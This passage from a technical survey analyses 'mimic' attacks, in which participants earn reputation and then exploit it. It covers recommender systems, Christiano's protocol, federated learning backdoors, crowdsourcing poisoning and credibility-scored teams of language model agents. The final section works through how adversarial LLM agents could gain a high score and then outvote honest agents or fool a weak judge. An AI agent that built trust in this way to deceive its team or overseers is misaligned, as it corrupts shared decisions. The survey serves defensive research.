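The attacker removed 0.178 of error and added 0.132, so the system is better off by 0.046. Any further lies can add at most 0.012 in total, because that is all the reputation the attacker has left. If it had lied from the start, it would have done about 0.07 of damage, however long it continued.

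In this example, a truthful vote raises reputation by a quarter and a lie cuts it by three-quarters. These rates come from the measured effect of each vote, whereas the asymmetric rules in the previous section use hand-picked penalties. A rater who repeats the current prediction gains no reputation, because p and q are then equal.

### What the limit costs honest raters

An honest rater also starts with almost no influence, so the system at first ignores most of what the rater knows. The next table shows how much accuracy is lost if the rater is always right, the prediction is 0.5 before each vote, and the designer accepts total damage of 1.

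| Fake raters the system must withstand | Starting reputation | Items before the rater has full influence | Total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 62 | 13.9 |

Resnick and Sami prove that the information the system discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). For a fixed c, going from a thousand fake raters to a million therefore raises this limit by as much as going from one to a thousand. In a 2008 paper, they prove that any algorithm with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from every honest rater to withstand n fake ones.

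A system that limits the damage from fake raters must also limit the influence of real experts at first, because some fake raters will be right by luck. If an attacker creates 1,000 identities that guess at random between two answers, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. A system that grants full influence after ten correct answers will grant it to that guesser. With a million identities, about one will be right 20 times in a row. The system can't distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser until the expert's record is better than chance would produce among all the identities.

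No useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake raters, because to do so it would have to discard all the information from honest raters.

### Help that nobody needed

The limiter measures each vote's immediate effect but does not account for what would have happened without that vote, and a mimic can exploit this. Suppose an honest rater with full influence always gives the right answer, and the mimic votes just before it on eleven easy items. The final predictions would have been equally good without the mimic, but the system credits the mimic with removing 1.53 of error and raises its reputation from 0.1 to 1.16. On the twelfth item, the mimic votes after the honest rater and moves the prediction from 1 to 0.

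That lie does 1 unit of harm, ten times the starting allowance. The theorem still holds because it counts the 1.53 units of earlier help, but the group would have been better off if the mimic had never joined. Resnick and Sami recognise that their measure is short-sighted in this sense and call for algorithms that also account for a rating's effect on later predictions. They consider the threat more serious in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker can easily predict how a well-known algorithm will react to its ratings.

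In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues object to rewarding the earliest voters, since attackers can rush to vote for an item that was going to be popular anyway. Their system recommends items such as news stories to one user at a time. Each voter has a trust value, and the system recommends any story whose voters' combined trust reaches a threshold. If no story reaches it, the system picks one at random. When the user dislikes a story, its voters lose half their trust. When the user likes a story that was still below the threshold, its voters' trust doubles, and those without any trust share a small amount.

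If the user likes a story that had already reached the threshold, nobody gains trust, because the system already had enough help. A mimic therefore earns nothing by praising an obvious choice. But attackers can use the same rule to stop honest voters from earning trust, by making sure good stories reach the threshold without them.

Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations grows with D log M, where M is the largest number of fake voters on any story and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes cover most of the good stories. The proof again uses a budget, this time of trust. With the recommended settings, each bad story above the threshold destroys trust worth at least half the threshold, while each good story below it creates at most one and a half times the threshold. The system therefore recommends at most three bad stories above the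 threshold for every good one below it, and good stories below it become rare once the honest users have built up trust.

They tested the system on a year of votes from the news site Digg. With 10 billion fake voters on every story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad. This fell to 4 per cent for someone who had used the system for a month before the attack began. These results don't contradict the limit that Resnick and Sami proved, because the number of fake identities voting on any one story is bounded, even though the total can grow indefinitely over time.

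### Christiano's protocol

All these systems assume that the same raters comment on many of one person's decisions. But in a large community, two people may deal with each other only once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a guarantee for that case.

The model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users get a chance to interact. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ that the other doesn't see. In Christiano's main example, a user can give up 1 unit of payoff to do someone a favour. The favour is worth slightly more than 1 to the recipient on average, but it is often worth nothing. When the recipient gets nothing, they can't tell whether the other user did the favour or only claimed to.

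Now choose any set H of users who follow the protocol. The benchmark OPT(H) is what they would have earned if they had always dealt with each other and never with anyone else. The protocol guarantees that their expected total payoff is at least

OPT(H) − O(ρ∛(NT²)),

where O(…) hides a constant factor. If there are k rounds per user, so that T = kN, the shortfall is ρk^(2/3) for each member of the community. Leaving out the constant and setting ρ to 1, that is 100 after 1,000 rounds per user, or 0.1 per round. After a million rounds per user it is 0.01 per round. If only half the users are honest, each honest user's share is twice as large.

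These figures don't depend on the size of the community, the number of dishonest users, or what those users do. The guarantee also holds for every possible H at once, so two groups with incompatible tastes can each treat the other as unhelpful outsiders and still do nearly as well as they would have alone.

The conference version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), focuses on users who decide whether to accept a resource, such as a film or a shop. It covers resources whose quality changes over time, and its guarantee holds even when most users are malicious.

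### How the planner decides who deals with whom

A central planner keeps a table with an entry P for each pair of users, which is the probability that the pair should deal with each other. Every entry starts at 1, so everyone trusts everyone. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses two numbers for each pair, a cut C and a join J, and the planner updates the entry:

new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P).

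For example, if P is 0.8, C is 0.3 and J is 0.1, the new probability is 0.8 − 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.58. The algorithm learns from the payoffs that users report. If two partners report different payoffs where the protocol expects them to match, the planner records the worst possible result, −ρ.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some honest group H earned far less than its benchmark. Then a fixed adjustment that joined every pair inside H and cut every pair with only one member in H would have helped a great deal. But a learning algorithm with a regret guarantee, such as multiplicative weights, ensures that no fixed adjustment of this type would have done much better than the ones it made. So H can't have earned far less than its benchmark. The planner never needs to know who belongs to H, because the argument works for any choice of H.

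The argument requires the table to change slowly, because an adjustment that would have improved yesterday's table might not improve today's if the table has changed too much. Slow learning also makes the shortfall grow with k^(2/3). Christiano proves that no protocol can reduce this growth below k^(1/2), using payoffs decided purely by coin flips. With such payoffs, there is always a group of users who in hindsight happened to do well together, but no planner could have identified them in advance. The influence limiter discards useful information because of the same difficulty in telling merit from luck.

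The planner's argument holds only if both partners receive the same payoff, but a favour leaves one user worse off and the other better off. If the users can pay each other, the one who gained compensates the other. Otherwise, the protocol gives each user a balance in an internal currency and adjusts the balances so that payoff plus the change in the logarithm of the balance is equal for both. This works if favours even out on average. With the logarithm, the planner gives less weight to a user's gains as they keep taking favours and run down their balance. A simple currency failed in Christiano's attempts because attackers could hoard it until honest users had none left to trade with.

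A mimic that deals directly with honest users of this protocol can benefit them first and later take back all that it gave, plus roughly ρk^(2/3). A mimic that only reviews shops or films gains much less from its build phase. The benchmark can already include every worthwhile resource, so when quality stays constant, accurate reviews can't raise honest users above the benchmark and create a surplus for the mimic to take back later. In that setting, the protocol avoids the influence limiter's problem with unneeded help.

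### One decision worth fifty others

The influence limiter treats all items as equally important. A mimic that starts with a reputation of 0.1 reaches full influence after eleven truthful votes on small items, which together reduce error by 1.53. If it then lies about an item worth 50 times as much when the prediction is 0.5, it causes 37.5 units of harm.

A small change to the formula restores the bound. For an item with stake s, the system can set β to min(1, R/s) and multiply the change in reputation by s. No rater can then lose more reputation than it has, so the original proof works for damage weighted by stakes. The same mimic would have 2 per cent influence on the large item and do 0.59 of harm. It would have to tell the truth on 207 small items to gain full influence over the large one.

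As with value-weighted ratings, an honest expert with the same record gets only 2 per cent too. The system also has to know the stakes before the vote, which is difficult if only the attacker knows which decision matters.

Christiano's guarantee already accounts for stakes because it adds up payoffs. But ρ has to cover the largest stake, and the permitted shortfall is proportional to ρ. If ordinary payoffs are at most 1 and a single rare one can reach 50, the permitted shortfall after 1,000 rounds per user rises from 100 to 5,000. An honest user couldn't earn that much from ordinary dealings in those rounds, so the guarantee isn't useful yet. Even after 125,000 rounds per user, it allows a loss of 1 per round.

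Christiano would like a bound that limits the community's total damage from rare, extreme harms, such as physical assaults, to a fixed amount per dishonest user, however long the protocol runs. Finding such a bound remains an open problem.

### Verdicts that come late or never

The budget works only if the system deducts for each lie before the next vote. Suppose the mimic in the five-round example has reached a reputation of 0.195, and the verdicts on its next ten items arrive together only after the tenth. It can lie on all ten with the same influence and do 1.07 of harm, almost eleven times its starting allowance.

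A system can close this gap by setting aside the reputation that each vote puts at risk and returning it once the verdict arrives. The ten lies could then do at most 0.195 of harm in total. But honest raters would have to spread their influence just as thinly, and they would have less of it the longer verdicts took.

Setting reputation aside doesn't help if verdicts never arrive. An attacker can time a lie so that nobody checks it. In a recommender, an attacker who gives a good film a low rating may keep the target from ever watching it, so the attacker loses no reputation for the lie. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias among the problems still to solve. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes a design in which reviewers stake reputation on their assessments and lose it if the assessments prove wrong. In its simulations, the system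 rarely settled criticism of a paper, because the evidence needed was seldom available.

Christiano's protocol works even with very noisy feedback, as the example of the favours shows, but it needs a report after every round. If m pairs interact at the same time, the protocol's shortfall grows at least in proportion to m. Christiano suspects that a better protocol could reduce this to roughly the logarithm of m, and shows that in some cases no protocol could do better.

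### Harm that nobody can undo

The influence limiter at least requires a mimic to help before it can do more than a small allowance of harm, so the system never relies on the mimic's promise to make amends. But the limiter still counts the earlier help as offsetting the later harm. If a mimic's help saved a company small amounts on hundreds of purchases and its one lie destroyed the company, the sum might balance only because someone put a finite price on the company.

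To keep its table from changing too fast, Christiano's planner never lets the probability of a deal fall to zero. If it plans for 1,000 rounds per user, each pair keeps at least a 10 per cent chance of dealing with each other, even if one of them has betrayed everyone so far. This is reasonable for favours, where another small loss hardly matters, but not for access to something an attacker could destroy.

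Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most regret guarantees assume all mistakes are recoverable. They propose multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up payoffs. A system with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total chance of catastrophe, not only the average per round, to approach zero.

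Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm that stops asking a trusted mentor what to do will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask less and less often. This suggests that a reputation system should send irreversible decisions to an outside judge. The judge can't be the agent with the highest score, because a mimic could earn that score.

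Another option is a fixed limit on how much any one participant can change a single result, whatever its record. Resnick and Sami mention a voting scheme of this kind and explain why they chose differently. A fixed limit reduces the damage a participant can do on each item, but it ignores more of what good raters know. If no rater's influence could exceed 0.1, the harm from the mimic's lie about the large item would fall from 37.5 to 2.6, although ten mimics voting together could still do much more harm.

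### Extensions and use in practice

Neither the influence limiter nor Christiano's protocol appears to have run in a live system. Christiano calls the protocol far from practical. For N users, its learning algorithm uses a table with 3N rows and 3N columns, which is nine trillion entries for a million users. In the favours example, each user might need tens of thousands of interactions before the guarantee became useful, though Christiano thinks better bounds could reduce this to hundreds.

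The protocol also relies on honest users to report their payoffs truthfully, although each could gain a little by understating them. It doesn't discourage Sybil attacks, since each fake identity can add some damage. Christiano suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit of at least ρ before each deal with an established user.

Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2012), in *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems*, simulated a loose adaptation of the influence limiter for lists of the most popular news stories. The adaptation assigns reputations to stories instead of readers, and gives new clicks less weight when they arrive suspiciously fast. In a simulation with 1,500 readers, it resisted 50 fake clicks on a story about as well as a list chosen partly at random. However, ten fake clicks could go undetected and still push a story that had just missed the list onto it. The influence limiter's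 original theorem does not apply to the adaptation because too much was changed.

Rater weights remain attractive even without such a proof, as a recent proposal for Community Notes shows. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, publishes a note when people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) report in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the programme's model, after allowing for ideology, gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality. They propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings match the quality estimates derived from everyone's ratings.

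In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on widely rated notes. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. But their theoretical argument covers naive attacks, in which the attackers can be identified from their ratings. A mimic's ratings would look accurate until it chose to lie. The method also has no outside source of truth, so it cannot measure harm and deduct it from a budget.

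## How does the attack affect federated learning and crowdsourcing?

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with clients such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model. It never sees the data, so it can't check directly whether a client trained honestly. Some servers therefore give each client a reputation score and use it to weight the average or to choose which clients take part.

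A client can send useful updates until its score is high and then send harmful ones. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine are honest but have unusual data that keeps their scores at 0.5, while a mimic has built up a score of 1. The mimic's update then gets 18 per cent of the weight in the average instead of 10. This is a much smaller gain than under log-odds weights, where each mimic counted for eight honest agents. But every harmful update moves the average a little, while a lie in a vote does harm only if it wins.

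The server usually doesn't know what a correct update would look like, so it scores clients on how closely their updates resemble other clients' updates or their own earlier ones. A mimic can therefore send harmful updates and keep its score, provided those updates look ordinary.

### Damage that stays in the model

A harmful update changes the model that every client starts from in the next round, whereas a dishonest seller cheats one buyer at a time. Honest training may slowly repair the damage. If each honest round closed 5 per cent of the remaining gap between the damaged model and a sound one, about 36 per cent of the gap would remain after 20 rounds. However, *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) reports that after a severe attack, the model may not regain its accuracy even after several rounds without attacks.

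Backdoors last for a different reason. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker in a photograph, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) cites an earlier demonstration that one client can install a backdoor in a single round. Honest clients' data rarely contains the trigger, so their training does little to correct the backdoor. The attacks tested in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) include Neurotoxin, which also avoids the parameters that matter most to ordinary training, so later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

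A mimic may therefore need to exploit its reputation only once. If the server expels it in the next round, the damaged model remains.

### Small harms that add up

Many defences replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, and treat each round separately. A mimic can't build up credibility with such a server, because the server ignores past behaviour. However, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that attackers can defeat every rule of this kind by coordinating small harms over time.

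These attackers keep their changes small enough to pass for the normal variation among honest updates, which differ because each client trains on a random sample of data. Suppose honest updates to one parameter have a standard deviation of 1, and five of 25 clients each shift theirs by 0.5 in the same direction. None of these updates looks odd by itself. If the server takes a plain average, the shifts move that average by 0.1 per round. Over 100 rounds that adds up to 10, while the random noise adds up to only about 2.

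Updates from honest participants counteract the error as it grows. But Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any aggregation rule that uses no information from earlier rounds, some error remains on certain training problems however long training continues. This remaining error grows with the share of attackers and the amount of noise.

Their remedy, worker momentum, has each client send a running average of its updates instead of the latest one. If clients keep 99 per cent of the old average each round, the noise from honest clients in the example shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.07, while the attackers' shift stays at 0.5 and so stands out. The server also limits how far any one client can move the result. In image-recognition tests with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tried.

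This defence uses memory without rewarding a good record. A client that has behaved well for 1,000 rounds has no more influence than any other, so an attacker gains nothing by building credibility first. The guarantee also covers malicious clients that behave honestly at first and attack later, because it holds whatever attackers send and whenever they send it. But it assumes that clients have similar data and that the set of malicious clients stays fixed, and it doesn't cover backdoors. If attackers can act through different clients each round, the proof of failure applies to every method, with or without memory.

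Rules that discard unusual updates can also reduce a model's accuracy when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Median-based rules reached only 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they treated what clients learned about the other eight as outliers.

### Reputation schemes and the attackers they faced

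A server that remembers who sent which updates can catch persistent attackers, but if it also gives more weight to clients with good records, a mimic can exploit it. Four recent schemes take this risk: FLARE (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025); Hybrid Reputation Aggregation; Fast, Private, and Protected; and R2CFL (Bouchiha and Blanc). Only two were tested against attackers that behaved honestly at any point.

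| Scheme | Study | Clients | Malicious clients | Attackers' behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Younesi and colleagues | 100 | 20 | One type was honest in 70% of rounds; the others were malicious throughout |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | Sheikhi and colleagues | 10 | 7 | Malicious throughout |
| Fast, Private, and Protected | Assumpcao and Villas | 12 | 1 | Malicious throughout |
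| R2CFL | Bouchiha and Blanc | 20 | 6 | Backdoor attackers usually started at round 60; the others were malicious throughout |

FLARE scores each client on how well its update agrees with its past updates, how far it lies from other clients' updates, and how regularly the client takes part. Clients with low scores get less weight, and those with very low scores get none. Reputation rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one.

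Under that rule alone, a client whose attacks are all detected would neither gain nor lose reputation overall if it attacked in a quarter of its rounds. The attackers in the test did so in 30 per cent of rounds, so they would have lost an average of 0.01 in reputation per round. At 20 per cent, they would have gained 0.01. The real figures may differ because FLARE also recalculates a client's reputation from its three scores whenever the client takes part.

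Against these alternating attackers, models trained with FLARE reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, 87.0 per cent on small photographs and 83.7 per cent on house numbers. When Younesi and colleagues switched off the part of FLARE that makes lost reputation slow to recover, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 7.8 points. The same change reduced accuracy by 4.4 to 5.4 points against three simple attacks that never paused, and by a reported 9.4 and 12.5 points against two that never paused but imitated honest updates. Slow recovery therefore also helped against attackers that did not change their behaviour.

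FLARE did much worse against ALIE, in which colluding attackers estimate what honest updates look like and send harmful ones that fit the pattern. On the photographs, the model's loss, a measure of its error, rose from 1.5 without an attack to 3.8. These attackers didn't need a build phase because their harmful updates looked normal.

Before using an update, the server in Hybrid Reputation Aggregation measures its distance from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. An update within a distance of 3 gets full weight, one beyond 7 gets none, and those in between get partial weight. The server multiplies this weight by the client's reputation, which is a running average of the client's weights.

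An obviously harmful update therefore has no effect, however good its sender's record, whereas in the basic loop a betrayer still votes with the weight its old behaviour earned. But a mimic that keeps its harmful updates within a distance of 3 keeps its full weight and reputation. The reputation only records the results of the distance check, so it doesn't reflect any harm the check misses.

On data from a test 5G network, the full scheme reached 98.66 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.77 per cent without reputation and 78.52 per cent with reputation but without the distance check on the current update. Remembering persistent attackers therefore helps, but these results don't show what a mimic could do. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory build trust and then attack selectively.

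The scheme's success when seven of the ten clients were attackers probably also depended on the attackers using different attacks. If all seven had sent the same update, that update would have been the geometric median, and the honest clients would have been the outliers. The paper describes all its improvements over rival methods as statistically significant, but its table supports this for only three of nine.

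R2CFL was tested against the attack closest to mimicry. R2CFL blends each update with the most similar ones, partly according to reputation, and then keeps the updates that lie closest together. Clients gain reputation when the server keeps their updates. In the main tests, the backdoor attackers behaved honestly for 60 rounds before they attacked.

Building reputation before attacking gained the attackers almost nothing. On images of clothing, the backdoor worked on about 10 per cent of test images whether the attack began at round 0, 30 or 60. But the same filter stopped the attack equally well without reputation, to within 0.1 percentage points.

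When the attack started later, the server wrongly rejected a larger share of honest clients, rising from 0 to 7 and then 13 per cent. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that this is because attackers had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that the server's filter rejects some clients even when everyone is honest. In a test without attackers, it rejected 19 per cent of them. A later attack therefore means more rounds in which all clients behave honestly and any rejection is wrong.

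Bouchiha and Blanc also report that honest clients ended with an average reputation of about 0.82 and malicious ones with about 0.10. These figures come from a separate simulation, which assumed the server detected malicious clients at the same high rate in every round. That assumption rules out a build phase, so the figures don't show how far a mimic's reputation would fall.

### How long a penalty lasts

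Fast, Private, and Protected is designed to work with secure aggregation, which masks clients' updates so that the server can compute only their sum. The server therefore judges the model instead of individual updates. After each round, a group of clients tests the new model on their own data and reports the loss. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores that model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the round by a penalty factor. Otherwise, it multiplies their reputations by a recovery factor, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with higher reputations are more likely to be chosen again.

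If the penalty factor is 0.5 and the recovery factor is 1.05, one penalty halves a client's reputation, and the client needs 15 good rounds to restore it, because 1.05¹⁵ is the first power of 1.05 above 2. A mimic could then attack in one of every 16 rounds in which it trains and start each attack with a full reputation.

Honest clients are also penalised for the mimic's attacks. In the experiments, six of the 12 clients trained in each round. If the server chose all clients equally often, each honest client would be present for five of every 11 attacks by the mimic, and would be penalised in about one of every 35 rounds in which it trained. Both the honest client and the mimic would return to full reputation between penalties.

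Assumpcao and Villas tested a penalty that multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 and a reward that multiplies it by 1.2. Since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02, a single good round erases a penalty. A client that alternated between severe attacks and good rounds would never have fallen below a reputation of 0.85, the lowest of any honest client in the experiments. The attacker they tested always sent either random noise or a reversed update, and its reputation fell to about 0.05. The model still reached about 80 per cent accuracy, the same as without an attacker.

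Restoring an earlier model works well against lasting damage if the server detects it. But the server compares each new model with the last one it approved. If the loss rose by 20 per cent every round, the server would approve every model, and the loss would double in four rounds. A backdoor might not raise the loss on ordinary data at all, and Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

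A mimic could also use the penalty against other clients. If eight clients reported a loss of 1 and a ninth falsely reported more than 3.25, the average would exceed the limit. The server would discard a good model and penalise every client that had trained it.

### Truth discovery and disguised workers

Crowdsourcing systems collect answers from many workers, who might rate the mood of a text or report the local temperature. Their operators often don't know the right answers, so many use truth discovery, which estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, explain how a common version called CRH works. It starts with equal weights and takes a weighted average of the answers to each task. It then gives worker u the weight

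wᵤ = ln(D/Dᵤ),

where Dᵤ is the worker's total squared distance from those averages and D is the sum for all workers. It recalculates the averages with the new weights, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

The method gives more weight to workers whose answers agree with its own results. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes how attackers exploit this by answering some tasks reliably and giving wrong answers to the tasks they are targeting. The reliable answers don't have to come first, because the system can process all the tasks together, so a reliable answer can add weight to a wrong answer the worker gave earlier.

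For example, suppose four honest workers and one very careful mimic complete 100 ordinary tasks and one target task, whose true answer is 0. On the ordinary tasks, each honest worker's squared distances add up to 1,000, while the mimic's add up to 10. On the target task, the honest workers answer 0 and the mimic answers 10. A plain average gives 2. If the distances on the ordinary tasks stay fixed, truth discovery settles on 4.5, because the mimic ends with a weight of 4.6 and each honest worker with 1.4.

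With two such mimics among the five workers, the plain average is 4, but truth discovery gives 7.6. That result is closer to the false answer than to the true one, so the honest workers look less reliable than the mimics on that task.

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a mimicry attack on the Dawid–Skene model and tested it on real crowdsourcing data. The model is a standard method for multiple-choice labels that estimates how often each worker makes each type of mistake. As *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* explains, the attack searches for answers that cause as many wrong final labels as possible while raising the malicious workers' estimated reliability. Disguised workers agree with the majority where doing so barely weakens the attack, because workers who simply disagree lose most of their weight. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd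 Sensing Systems* applies the same idea to networks that collect sensor readings.

Fang and colleagues calculated harmful answers for CRH without first having the malicious workers earn credibility through honest work. These workers answered only the targeted tasks and stayed within the range of honest answers. In a dataset where workers rated the emotion in texts from −100 to 100, making 10 per cent of workers malicious produced an average squared error of 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale.

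Fang and colleagues propose a defence that divides the workers on each task into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. This limits a mimic's influence, because a worker with a very large weight can corrupt only its own group. If the five workers in the example formed three groups, a single mimic would affect one group, and the median would be the true answer, 0. Two mimics in separate groups would still succeed. Another of their defences estimates how much each worker influences the results and removes those who look malicious. Both defences substantially reduced the error in the researchers' tests.

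### Hidden test questions

An operator can also mix in test questions whose answers it already knows, without telling workers which ones they are. These questions give outcome feedback that doesn't depend on other workers' answers, so colluding workers can't make a wrong answer count as right.

Test questions work well against workers who are careless or lie often. Someone who lies at random on 5 per cent of tasks has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 test questions. At one lie per 1,000 tasks, the chance falls to 2 per cent. A disguised worker who lies only about one restaurant or road can pass every test unless a test covers it.

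The operator therefore has to make test questions look like the tasks an attacker would want to corrupt. If half the questions about a valuable subject were tests, each lie would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught, as with a random audit of half the tasks. But the operator would then spend half its budget for that subject on answers it already had. It also can't write such tests for questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as how heavy the traffic is now.

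Federated learning has a close equivalent. FLTrust, one of the rival methods in Sheikhi and colleagues' experiments, scores each client's update using a small trusted dataset that it assumes the server has. Assumpcao and Villas point out that data resembling the clients' private data can be hard to find. Even with such data, a backdoored update can pass the test, as a disguised worker can, because the harm appears only on inputs that the test doesn't contain.

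## Which systems that weight language model agents by credibility are exposed?

In a team of language model agents, several models usually answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and combine the results. If every agent gets one vote, the weaker agents can outvote the best one. Suppose one agent is right 95 per cent of the time and four others 60 per cent of the time, all independently. An equal vote is then right 80 per cent of the time. The log-odds rule is right 95 per cent of the time, because here it follows the best agent whatever the others say. It would also follow a mimic with the same record, which could then decide every answer.

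Designers also use weights to limit the influence of bad agents, because simpler protections are unreliable. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding agents, debate rounds or simple prompt instructions doesn't reliably protect a team from a persuasive adversary. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, 2026) finds biases in agents' decisions that resemble those of human groups. Agents also increasingly have a public record, because registries and marketplaces now publish ratings of them (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniRep*).

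How exposed a team is depends on how its agents earn credibility. A judge's verdict on the team's answer determines credibility in the first design below, and a shift in the group's opinion determines it in the second.

### Credit from a judge

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score between 0 and 1, starting at a default such as 0.5. After each question, a judge, which is itself a language model, rates the team's final answer with a reward between −1 and 1. It compares the answer with the correct one if that is available. The system then updates each agent's score:

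new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The learning rate η sets how fast credibility scores change. An agent's contribution is its share of influence on the final answer, and the shares add up to 1. An agent that persuades the team of a wrong answer therefore has a large contribution and loses a lot of credibility. A coordinator, usually another language model, receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

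One way to measure an agent's contribution is its Shapley value, which averages the difference the agent makes when it joins each possible smaller group. With five agents, this takes up to 32 combined answers, and many more if the agents talk to one another, because each smaller group would have to hold its own discussion. For teams that communicate, a judge instead reads the conversation and estimates each agent's share. The agents never see these estimates, as a precaution against gaming, but a mimic can still raise its score by helping the team reach right answers.

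The main tests used teams of two honest agents and three adversaries that inserted subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In the random layout, the system randomly chose six of the ten possible links between agents for each question. In the chain, agents were ordered by credibility and talked only to their neighbours. The table shows accuracy when the coordinator used credibility scores and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same coordinator without them.

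| Model and layout | School maths (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice maths and statistics (MMLU-MS) | Competition maths (MATH) | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, random | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 40.0 (+7) | 52.0 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2, chain | 43.0 (+20) | 44.0 (+16) | 32.0 (+15) | 84.0 (+20) |
| Mistral, random | 12.0 (+6) | 21.0 (+9) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 86.0 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13.0 (+11) | 32.0 (+6) | 8.0 (+6) | 77.0 (−7) |
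| Qwen2.5, random | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43.0 (+25.5) | 65.0 (none given) | 59.0 (+17) |
| Qwen2.5, chain | 60.0 (+10) | 52.0 (+10) | 59.8 (+9) | 90.0 (+5) |

Scores helped in 22 of the 24 comparisons and kept accuracy steady as the number of adversaries in a team of five rose from one to four. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of 31 per cent, while simpler methods never got above 24 per cent.

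A plain majority vote was a stronger baseline than the coordinator without scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that it beat the credibility system on school maths and came second on the multiple-choice questions, even though most of the voters were adversaries. The vote did well because adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the adversaries may have been hiding after misleading the others, or that the honest agents may have persuaded them to switch.

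That switching happened within a single question. The adversaries were instructed to be adversarial, so none of them behaved honestly on a series of questions before turning. Ebrahimi and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that more sophisticated adversaries might evade the scores. The gains are therefore evidence that the system can find agents that keep lying, which is much easier than stopping a mimic.

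The update rule uses only an agent's influence and the quality of the team's answer, not the agent's own answer. If a mimic lies and the team still gets the question right, the reward is positive, which suggests that the mimic would lose nothing unless the judge estimated its contribution as negative. Shapley values would penalise the failed lie, because it would have harmed some of the smaller groups, but the version for agents that talk to one another penalises only lies that succeed.

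Suppose two mimics and three honest agents start at 0.5, η is 0.1, and the team combines answers by a weighted vote. During the build phase every answer is right, and the judge credits each mimic with 35 per cent of the result and each honest agent with 10 per cent, because the mimics do most of the persuading. After 21 questions the mimics have reached the maximum of 1 and the honest agents are at 0.62, so the mimics outvote them by 2.00 to 1.85. If contributions stay the same and each false answer earns a reward of −1, the mimics win the next four votes and lose the fifth.

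The maximum score of 1 limits this damage because no agent can count for more than twice as much as a newcomer. A single mimic couldn't win such a vote against four honest agents with scores of 0.62. But the team's real coordinator is a language model, and the design doesn't require it to treat a score of 1 as exactly twice a score of 0.5.

The system also depends heavily on its judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama model, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on school maths fell by 54 per cent, because bad estimates of contribution corrupted the scores. They concede that if a specialised judge is good enough to fix such errors, it may make more sense to give the judge the task directly. A mimic can also target a weak judge, because on questions with no known answer, a lie that convinces the judge counts as a success and raises the liar's score.

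### Credit for anticipating the crowd

He and colleagues designed Credibility Governance for questions where the truth emerges slowly, such as which of two scientific theories deserves funding. Agents back one option per round, and each option's share of the total weight determines its share of resources. An agent's weight is

weight = confidence × e^(2c),

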